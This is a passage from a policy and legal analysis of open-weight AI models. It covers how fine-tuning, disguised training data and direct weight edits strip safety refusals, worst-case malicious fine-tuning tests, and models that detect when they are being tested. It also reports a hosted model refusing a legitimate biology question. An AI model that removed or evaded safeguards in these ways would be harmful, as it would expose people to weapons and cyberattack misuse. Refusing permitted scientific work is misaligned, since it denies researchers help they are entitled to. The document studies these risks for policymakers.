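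Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against a much weaker attack than the one used on the models in *Deep Ignorance*. They tried to restore each removed subject with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the text O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover part of the knowledge.

Both methods require the developer to plan the separation before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents REX, a method for models that already exist. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and use only some of them for each piece of text. REX adds new subnetworks, moves hazardous knowledge into them through further training, and removes them before release. A light round of unlearning then targets any hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the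 model. That last step may be a weakness, since fine-tuning has often reversed unlearning.

Removing a module has the same main weakness as filtering, because users can still give the model documents containing the missing knowledge. It also takes that knowledge away from defenders. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model when it was attacked in July 2026, and a version without its cybersecurity module might have been much less help. The developer also has to guard the removed module as carefully as a secret model, because anyone who stole it could add it back to the released model.

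### Doesn't hosted fine-tuning have the same weakness?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, argues in *The Open Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights doesn't address the real problem. Qi and co-authors broke the safeguards on a hosted model as well as an open one, so the weakness lies in fine-tuning, which many hosts sell. According to Toh and Jain, Zhan and co-authors also removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service.

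Gomes is right that keeping weights secret does not make refusals harder to remove. Removal is also not clearly cheaper when the weights are public. Toh and Jain say it is far cheaper, but the attack through OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents.

A company can do more to stop fine-tuning from removing safeguards when it hosts the model than when it releases the weights. A host receives the training examples and can reject suspicious ones. It can test the altered model before the customer uses it, filter its answers, and delete it if something goes wrong. It can also stop selling fine-tuning altogether. Hossain and colleagues note that defences that act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards work only for hosts.

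Attackers can get past these checks by disguising harmful training data so that each example looks innocent, and a host may not notice the change until someone has misused the model. Even then, the host still has the model on its own servers. An attacker using a published model never has to send the training data to anyone, and can also alter the weights directly, without any training, which hosts do not normally allow.

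The objection is therefore a good reason to regulate hosted fine-tuning, but it does not show that hosted fine-tuning is as risky as releasing the weights. A legislature could require hosts to test customers' altered models without restricting publication, but nobody can test every downloaded copy.

### What could a training-stage law expect to keep?

If a state required every large developer to train its models to refuse requests for help with weapons, the law would still do some good after release. Most people use a model as they find it, and the refusals would stop some impulsive or casual misuse. But businesses could weaken the refusals by accident, and a serious attacker could remove them cheaply or download a copy with them already removed.

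A law requiring developers to filter weapons-related biology out of pretraining data would leave more protection in place after release. The knowledge would stay missing when a business adapted the model, and an attacker would need suitable documents and probably an expert to restore it. Such a law would also change what developers do. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Developers of six families mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, often in only a few sentences, and no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may do more than they report.

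In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, filtering might have left both companies' models with too little knowledge to help novices grow a virus. But if the laboratory-planning program supplied the missing papers, a filtered model might have used them as well as an unfiltered one.

Lawmakers should expect less from these safeguards against cyberattacks, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers and GRAM's cybersecurity module has so far worked only in small models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that some models might enable severe misuse if developers published their weights, even with safeguards. Rules about training would make publishing such a model less dangerous, but not safe.

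## How much catastrophic risk does an open release add?

A developer can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model, but a capable open model will still help some people do harm. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what already exists from other models and tools. It can be close to zero even for a dangerous model, if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

### Choosing the right comparison

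Suppose that groups of 100 novices attempt a difficult laboratory step, each group with a different kind of help. The numbers are invented.

| Help available | Novices who succeed |
|---|---|
| Search engine and textbooks | 5 |
| Best hosted model, with its host's safeguards | 8 |
| Best open model already published, American or foreign | 12 |
| New open model | 15 |
| Best hosted model, with its safeguards switched off | 25 |

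The release adds 3 successes, because attackers will use the best help they can get, and before the release that was the older open model. Comparing the new model with a search engine instead would give 10. The result is the same whether the older model came from California or Beijing.

An open model can trail the best closed models and still be the most useful one to an attacker. The last row can mislead people about this because customers can't normally get the hosted model without its safeguards. A developer could correctly say that its open model is much weaker than the best hosted one (15 against 25), but the version of the hosted model that customers can get is worth only 8.

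The numbers also depend on the attacker. A state weapons programme with its own virologists might gain nothing from any of these models. A release can also reduce risk overall if it helps defenders more than attackers, which is more plausible for software than for biological viruses.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones in months. They find a closed model that performed about as well as a given open model and count the time between the two releases. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the lag in hacking ability. The paper put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

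AISI tested two open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways. It first gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical job but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

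AISI also put the models into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measured how far they got without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months old and had not been the best of its time.

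AISI trusts its results on the short tasks more than those on the ranges, because it used only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The ranges had no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-defended bank. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers asked again.

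The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result that month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed model from February in hacking and one from December 2025 in overall ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Barry found that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged further in hacking than GLM-5.2 had on AISI's short tasks.

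| Estimate | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, unpublished 2025 tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
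| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, given that they rest on different tests. AISI had earlier cited outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months, and most of the 2026 figures fall in that range, so they don't show that the lag is still shrinking.

Models with similar overall ability can also differ greatly in hacking ability. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the strongest closed model in overall ability, but CAISI gave it 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 had scored 21%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 57% with its host's safeguards off. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2%.

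A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much the newest abilities matter. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking skill that closed models made in April. Closed models' hacking skill has since jumped again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests on a harder cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one with this ability would appear in the first half of 2027.

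#### Biology

There seems to be no comparable estimate for biology, which matters more for the worst catastrophes. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how readily the model answers, not how accurately.

General science tests are a rough measure, but they suggest that open models are close to the frontier in textbook knowledge. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91%, against 93% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a harder test of scientific reasoning, it scored 74.5%, against 83% for Mythos Preview. Growing a virus also takes practical skill, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. AISI reports that AI models now beat PhD-level experts at writing laboratory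 protocols and troubleshooting lab work, but this finding covers AI models in general and doesn't show how far open ones lag.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most of these tests used open models as their developers released them. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields and then testing it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

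For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model could browse the web as it worked. For hacking, the team had it write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

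OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own hosted model o3 and with open models that anyone could already download. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which had not reached "High" in either field, the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, OpenAI found another open model that already scored at or near the same level.

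The study is a good example for others because it tested what an attacker could train the model to do, using better training tools than most attackers have. However, the company was testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. The tests were also only proxies for an attack, so a low score is reassuring only if they measure the skills an attacker needs.

The answer also goes out of date, even though the weights never change, because attackers may find better ways to fine-tune gpt-oss or connect it to tools that did not exist in 2025. The old result is even less useful for judging a new model. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released months after gpt-oss, so its developer cannot rely on a finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3.

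A developer that compares its model only with other open models can also miss a large increase in risk that builds up over several releases. In the invented laboratory trial, the new model raised the number of successful novices from 12 to 15. If four more developers each publish a model that adds another 3, the number reaches 27, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own release added little. OpenAI avoided this problem by also asking whether gpt-oss reached a fixed level of danger.

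Neither AISI nor CAISI repeated this experiment on GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the model with its refusals in place. A legislature would learn more from a worst-case study of a leading 2026 open model, especially in biology, than from another estimate of the lag.

### GLM-5.3 and the evidence of misuse

GLM-5.3 is a useful test of the argument about open weights because it came out after a specific warning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software by itself. The company judged it too risky for general release and gave it only to vetted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic and others warned that serious harm could follow once such abilities spread.

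In August Z.AI announced that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company staged the release, delaying the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model resembled Mythos Preview in its ability to build attacks without human help. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of its rivals' models.

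Results from other tests are more mixed. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed ones. Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag also suggests that GLM-5.3 was somewhat behind Mythos Preview overall, since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about four months before GLM-5.3.

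When developers repair an open-source program such as the Firefox browser, the repair can become public before users receive the update, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned repairs of this kind into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal gang can easily afford that, but it would still have to lure people to a malicious page, get past other defences and make money from what it stole.

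Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. He thought the release would have sped up an existing trend toward more hacking rather than caused a sudden disaster. He added that people who had warned about open weights had in effect made a prediction, which GLM-5.3 was now testing.

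A few weeks later, there was a rush of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and not a cybersecurity expert. He also thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive overhaul of how the world maintains its software. As of 30 October, the chaos had mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and public infrastructure had kept working.

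Two months without a catastrophe is some, but not strong, evidence against the most alarming predictions about hacking, because a careful attacker might spend longer than that inside a network before doing any damage. It isn't evidence either way about biological attacks, which would take longer to prepare.

#### The South Korean bank breaches

In a serious case of misuse, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over several days in late September and early October 2026. A House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report on Chinese AI models cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source Chinese penetration testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Security companies use these hacking tools to look for weaknesses in their clients' systems.

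This is better evidence than a laboratory test, because the victims were real and presumably had security staff. But the case doesn't show how much the open weights contributed. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own servers, so the model's name doesn't show whether the attacker ran a private copy. A skilled attacker might have got in with a different model or with none. Estimating the marginal risk would require investigators to publish how the attacker ran the model and which steps the model carried out.

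#### Hardware

The largest models need data-centre chips to run, and CAISI used such chips to run GLM-5.2. This prevents a teenager with a gaming computer from running them, and probably most people who act on impulse.

It does less to stop an organised group, which can rent the chips by the hour or use a company that already hosts the model. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. A group that doesn't want a host watching must rent machines and set up the model itself, which takes more money and skill. The House committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing.

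### What would an American ban on publication gain?

An American ban would apply to developers within reach of American law. The strongest open models now come from China, and Mistral AI in France publishes weights too. Attackers anywhere, including in the United States, could still download those models.

Suppose a ban stops an American developer from publishing a model in January 2027. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model *k* months later, the ban delays attackers by *k* months. With *k* = 6, they have to wait until July. If an equally capable foreign model is already available, *k* = 0 and the ban causes no delay.

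The benefit of a delay depends on how people use the time. Suppose open access to such a model leads on average to one serious attack every 20 months. A six-month delay then prevents 0.3 attacks. If defenders also use those months to repair software, so that attacks come only every 40 months after the model is out, the repairs prevent another three attacks over the following ten years. Most of the benefit in this example comes from preparation, so a ban would do far more good if defenders already had a hosted model of the same strength.

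Project Glasswing shows that such a head start can help defenders. Vetted defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Biological threats have fewer quick fixes, because the human immune system can't be patched like software in six months, but governments could use the time to extend the screening of DNA orders.

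*k* is probably zero for the American open models of late 2026. The House committee found that no American open-weight model competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Forbidding an American company to publish a model weaker than GLM-5.3 would not limit an attacker, who could use GLM-5.3 instead.

The case for a ban is stronger when an American developer at the frontier publishes its model. The lag estimates suggest that *k* would then be around four to seven months, and possibly longer for hacking if Chinese models failed to match the latest jump. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their strongest models on their own servers, so a ban would matter mainly if one of them changed its policy, or if a company such as Meta published a model ahead of every open rival. A court applying intermediate or strict scrutiny would probably consider this difference too.

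Nobody can be sure of *k* in advance, partly because it depends on decisions in Beijing. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that analysts thought China might soon tighten its own rules because models like GLM-5.2 made open release a security risk for China too. The House committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If China stopped publishing them, an American ban could delay access by years instead of months, though a developer in France or elsewhere might still release similar models.

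American policy also affects *k*. Chinese developers can study American open weights, so a ban on publishing them might slow those developers slightly. But a ban would not stop them from copying the abilities of American hosted models. The committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this by using fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers.

#### American companies and Chinese models

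The House report, which the Republican chairs of two committees published on 20 November 2026, also shows how a ban could affect ordinary users. Over seven months the committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese open models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

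Three companies are a small sample, and the committee acknowledges that much of the use across the economy is hard to track. Still, the companies gave ordinary business reasons that would apply to many others. If a ban removed American open models from the market, some users would pay for a hosted American model, but others would download a Chinese one.

The chairs worry mainly about dependence on China, which is a different problem from catastrophic misuse. They compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. The two problems call for different policies. A broad ban on publishing weights would make it almost impossible to build an American alternative, which is the chairs' first recommendation. They also propose restricting the use of Chinese models, which would affect customers, not publication.

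A ban could make ordinary use less safe. An American developer might filter weapons-related biology out of its training data while a Chinese competitor does not. A determined attacker would choose the Chinese model anyway, but a ban would push hospitals, schools and small businesses towards it too.

### The benefits of open weights

Any estimate of marginal risk should subtract the harm that open models help prevent. The July break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example, because the company used GLM-5.2 to help contain the intrusion. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, which is faster than a hospital can change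 its own.

Both can be right about different victims. Hugging Face employs many people who know how to run an AI model in an emergency, and few hospitals do. A small hospital benefits from open models mainly when someone else uses them to find and fix flaws in the software it buys, and it still has to install the fixes. So the defensive benefit is likely to reach the best-prepared organisations first, while the extra attacks fall on everyone.

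Open weights also let outsiders test a model independently. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.AI could not see the questions or adjust the model during the test. Some of AISI's safety research needs direct access to weights too. A developer could arrange that access privately for a government institute, but is unlikely to do so for a graduate student without connections.

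Safeguards on hosted models get in the way of legitimate scientists too. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking six models about a method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and the four open models answered, and a molecular biologist gave two of the open ones the highest marks. The test had one question and one grader, so it shows only that the problem exists. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more willing to answer sensitive questions. That willingness also helps legitimate scientists, who probably far outnumber the dangerous people asking.

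If only a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies, and any government that can pressure them, decide who may use the models and for what. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable and Mythos for more than two weeks in June after the Commerce Department intervened. Nobody could have cut off a laboratory running its own copy of an open model, whether it was studying vaccines or doing something the department had good reason to stop.

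## Which narrower rules could reduce the gap, and would they survive in court?

As long as attackers can download an equally capable foreign model, a general American ban on publishing weights would protect few people and deprive many of useful models. A legislature could instead leave most releases alone and regulate particular steps before or after the upload. Such rules can recover some of what Birch, the invented company in the earlier example, lost when it published its model.

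### Testing the model an attacker could make

SB 53 lets developers choose their tests, so a company can probably comply by testing a model that still refuses harmful requests. A stricter rule would require the developer to fine-tune a copy of the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did voluntarily with gpt-oss, and report what the copy can do. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step for open releases.

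The law should require test results at several training budgets, because a copy trained with $10,000 of computing may look harmless when one trained with $1 million would not. Fine-tuning is only one way to alter a model. Tse and colleagues list others, such as editing the weights directly or merging two models, and they want developers to test again after any material change to the training data, the tools or the form of release. They also warn that leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

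This rule would give officials and customers test results that remain informative after someone modifies the model. But the developer could publish the weights anyway. The rule also would not have helped Birch, because the laboratory-planning program that made its model dangerous did not exist when Birch ran its tests.

The main free speech objection is to the reporting requirement. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let governments require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in advertising, and judges still disagree about how far that permission extends. A table of test scores fits that standard better than an essay about the company's values. The developer could also report confidentially, so that attackers wouldn't learn from the report which technique worked best.

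David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a regulator for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to wait in long queues for testing and approval while China imposes no such limits, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Those queues would arise only if developers needed approval. If developers only had to report, they could upload the weights on the day they filed.

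### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data has lasted better after release than other safeguards, at least for biology and in fairly small models. A law could name a few technical subjects, such as methods for making a virus more transmissible, and require developers to remove documents about them before training. An agency could keep the detailed list confidential and check samples of the filtered data. The rule would do much less against cyberattacks, and an attacker could still give the model the missing documents.

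A developer would object that the government was deciding what information its model may contain, much like ordering an encyclopaedia to drop an article. The government could answer that the list is short and technical, and that anyone may still publish and read the documents on it. But that answer partly weakens the case for the rule, because a court may ask what the public gains if the documents stay in every university library. The government would need to show that novices do better with a model trained on the documents than with the documents alone.

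The legislature would also have to decide which models to cover. If the rule applied to every large model, vetted laboratories would lose a useful hosted tool. If it applied only to models the developer meant to publish, the laboratories could keep that tool, especially if developers learn to store dangerous knowledge in a module they can remove before release. But the rule would then be a condition on publishing, which is easier to challenge as a restriction on speech.

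### Staged release

A law could require developers to offer hosted access for a minimum period, such as 30 days, before releasing the weights, following the order Z.AI chose for GLM-5.3. During that time the developer could still watch how people misused the model and fix or withdraw it, and defenders could use it to repair software. A 30-day wait would have been too short to catch Birch's problem, which came to light after three months.

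A fixed wait is a short restraint on publication, but it gives officials no discretion, which was the worst feature of the rules in Bernstein's case. A court might treat it as a neutral rule about timing, though its length would matter. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit struck down a 30-day notice requirement for marches and similar events in Dearborn, Michigan, because the city had not shown that it needed so long. A model release can usually wait more easily than a protest. The government would still have to justify delaying harmless models, so it would do better to require the wait only after a worrying test result.

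A staged release can also stop short of full publication and let only approved users download the weights. This preserves much of the research value, but one careless or dishonest user can make the weights public. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

### Liability for a careless release

A legislature could let victims sue a developer that published a dangerous model without reasonable care. American courts sometimes explain carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is negligent if

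B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, L is the size of the harm, and P is the probability that the harm happens without the precaution. Suppose filtering would have cost $1 million, and skipping it created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 billion outbreak. Then P × L is $2 million, so the developer should have filtered.

Nobody can estimate such a probability well, so a court would probably look at what careful developers do. It could use a voluntary framework, like the one from Concordia AI and Z.AI, as the standard.

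Liability encourages developers to be more careful before they release a model, but it gives nobody control over the file afterward. It also works badly when the harm is larger than everything the developer owns. A start-up with $50 million could pay only 2.5% of the damage from that outbreak, so the law might have to require insurance. Victims would also have to prove which model the attacker used, usually without a host's records. The developer would argue that the attacker's crime, not the release, caused the harm.

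The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes a related approach and will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Gomes's paper *The Open Weight Paradox* says that companies deploying modified models will be liable under it, but that liability does little about misuse by people who are not in business. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

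If weights are speech, the First Amendment limits damages after publication as well as prior restraints. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to make a publisher pay people who had relied on its mushroom guide and eaten poisonous mushrooms. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model has no such intention. A statute that covers only reckless releases, where the developer knew of a serious danger and ignored it, would therefore be more likely to survive in court than one that covers ordinary carelessness.

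### Duties on people who remove safeguards

Most of the danger from removing a model's refusals comes from sharing the modified model. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The answer may have been wrong, but Yoon's test shows that a novice needs no technical skill to get such an answer once somebody else has removed the guardrails.

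Existing thresholds don't cover someone who removes a model's refusals, because doing so takes very little computing power. A better rule would depend on what the modifier did. It could forbid anyone to distribute a version of a highly capable model while knowing that its safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks no longer work. Businesses that fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons could have a lighter duty to repeat a short safety test before distributing the model. The test would catch accidental damage to the safeguards, which a business such as a clinic might never notice.

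The rule should probably exempt changes that people make to a model for private use. A novelist who removes a model's refusals on a laptop to write a violent scene endangers nobody, and officials could hardly find out. The law would also need an exception for researchers, who need to share models with the refusals removed to test defences.

A distributor, like the original model's developer, would argue that the file is speech. The government has a useful precedent in *Corley*, which upheld a ban on posting software that unlocked DVDs. A ban on distributing unlocked models is similar, and it would still let the distributor publish the same model with its safeguards in place.

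That freedom also weakens the rule in practice, because an organised group could download the original model and privately remove its safeguards at little cost. The rule would mainly stop novices and impulsive people. Many uploaders are also anonymous or abroad, so enforcement would depend on the companies that host the files.

### Duties on cloud companies and repositories

A law could require companies that run published models for customers to filter requests, watch for attempts to make weapons, suspend the customers involved and report serious incidents. California's and New York's catastrophic-risk rules don't cover these companies. Where customers rent access, such a law would restore nearly all the protections that publication removes. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, July 2026) also recommends that policymakers pay more attention to companies that provide access and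 abandon export controls that fail. In any hosting rule, a duty to suspend dangerous customers is more likely to survive in court than a duty to block certain answers.

Companies that rent out bare machines see much less of what their customers do. A law could require these companies to verify their customers' identities, which would give investigators a name after an attack. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the rule never took effect. Such checks raise few speech problems, but they would not affect anyone who runs a model on a laptop.

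Model repositories are harder to regulate. One of them, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. A law could require repositories to remove a dangerous file after being notified of it, keep the original developer's warnings attached to modified copies, or check who downloads certain models.

Three legal limits apply:

- Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of other people's material, and it overrides conflicting state laws. A state duty on Hugging Face might therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the First Amendment. Congress could write its own exception.
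- Under *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case, a repository should be liable only for files it knows about.
- In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, and the police followed up. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint, although the commission had no power to ban anything. A removal order should therefore come from a court, not from an official's letter.

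MacCarthy wants a more ambitious rule that would require a review of all capable models, open and closed, and ban those that fail. He argues that a ban would hinder even bad actors who try to download the weights anyway, because they need a repository to get the file or a cloud company to run it, and American law can reach the main repositories and cloud companies. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies would not look for it there.

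MacCarthy compares this to bans on guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material. The comparison is fair on enforcement, since a law can do good without stopping everyone, but weaker on constitutional law. The First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material at all, and no court has put dangerous models in a category of unprotected speech. Matching software can also recognise known images, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's file, which can make copies harder to recognise. MacCarthy's ban would most easily deter ordinary companies, while a state or a well-funded gang could use machines abroad. He acknowledges this problem and proposes to solve it through cooperation with China.

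### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, where a few companies control something many others need. Khawam spent more than a decade as a State Department lawyer and led American delegations in treaty negotiations.

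His article opens with the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It required a licence for exports to any foreign person, even one inside the United States, and Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. Hosted access therefore gives regulators a point of control, but an imprecise one. The legal basis for using it is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had consistently said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

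Published weights have no switch of this kind, so controls have to act on something other than the file. Chips are the clearest candidate because a developer needs many of them to train a strong model, and anyone who runs the largest open models needs some too. A rule on chip sales restricts hardware, so it raises almost no speech objection. But some chips are still smuggled. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Chip controls also act slowly, and they do nothing about models that people can already download.

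A government can also control weights that a developer has not published, which amounts to a rule against theft and secret transfers. The abandoned federal rule of January 2025 did this, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that it exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

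### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour

The leading American labs want to cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. Agreements among competitors can violate antitrust law, so the labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect this cooperation.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that labs claiming that protection be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would protect labs from antitrust claims, but not from lawsuits by people their models harmed. The brief argues that many companies choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around.

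This would bring outside testing to open releases without a general licensing law. The speech objection looks weak because the scheme is voluntary, and a lab could decline the terms. The government may not use a benefit to make companies give up unrelated speech, but the bargain itself requires the release, so a safety check on that release is closely related to the bargain.

The scheme would cover only labs that wanted antitrust protection, so a start-up with nothing to gain from it or a developer in Beijing could still publish an untested model. The scheme would also increase the number of strong open models. That might reduce risk if tested American models replaced untested Chinese ones in hospitals and small businesses, but attackers could still choose whichever model helped them most. The benefit depends heavily on whether evaluators test the models after tampering.

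### Limits on foreign open models

Americans who want a Beijing developer's model can invoke the First Amendment, even though the developer cannot. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the case about communist mail from abroad. Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, sued when the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review* and sent him a card to return if he wanted it. The Supreme Court ruled for him without dissent, reasoning that having to ask for such mail would deter people, especially public employees such as teachers, who might fear for their jobs. In a concurring opinion, Justice William Brennan wrote that freedom to publish means little if willing readers cannot receive what others send.

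The law in *Lamont* only made people return a card, so a ban on downloading Chinese models would burden recipients far more. But that law singled out political ideas, and a rule that covered any model above a certain capability, wherever it came from, would be easier to defend. Recipients could rely on *Lamont* only if weights are speech or carry speech to them.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that Congress had a good reason unrelated to anyone's views, because China could use the app to collect sensitive data about 170 million American users. The justices stressed that the ruling was narrow and depended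 on TikTok's size, its data and its ties to a foreign adversary.

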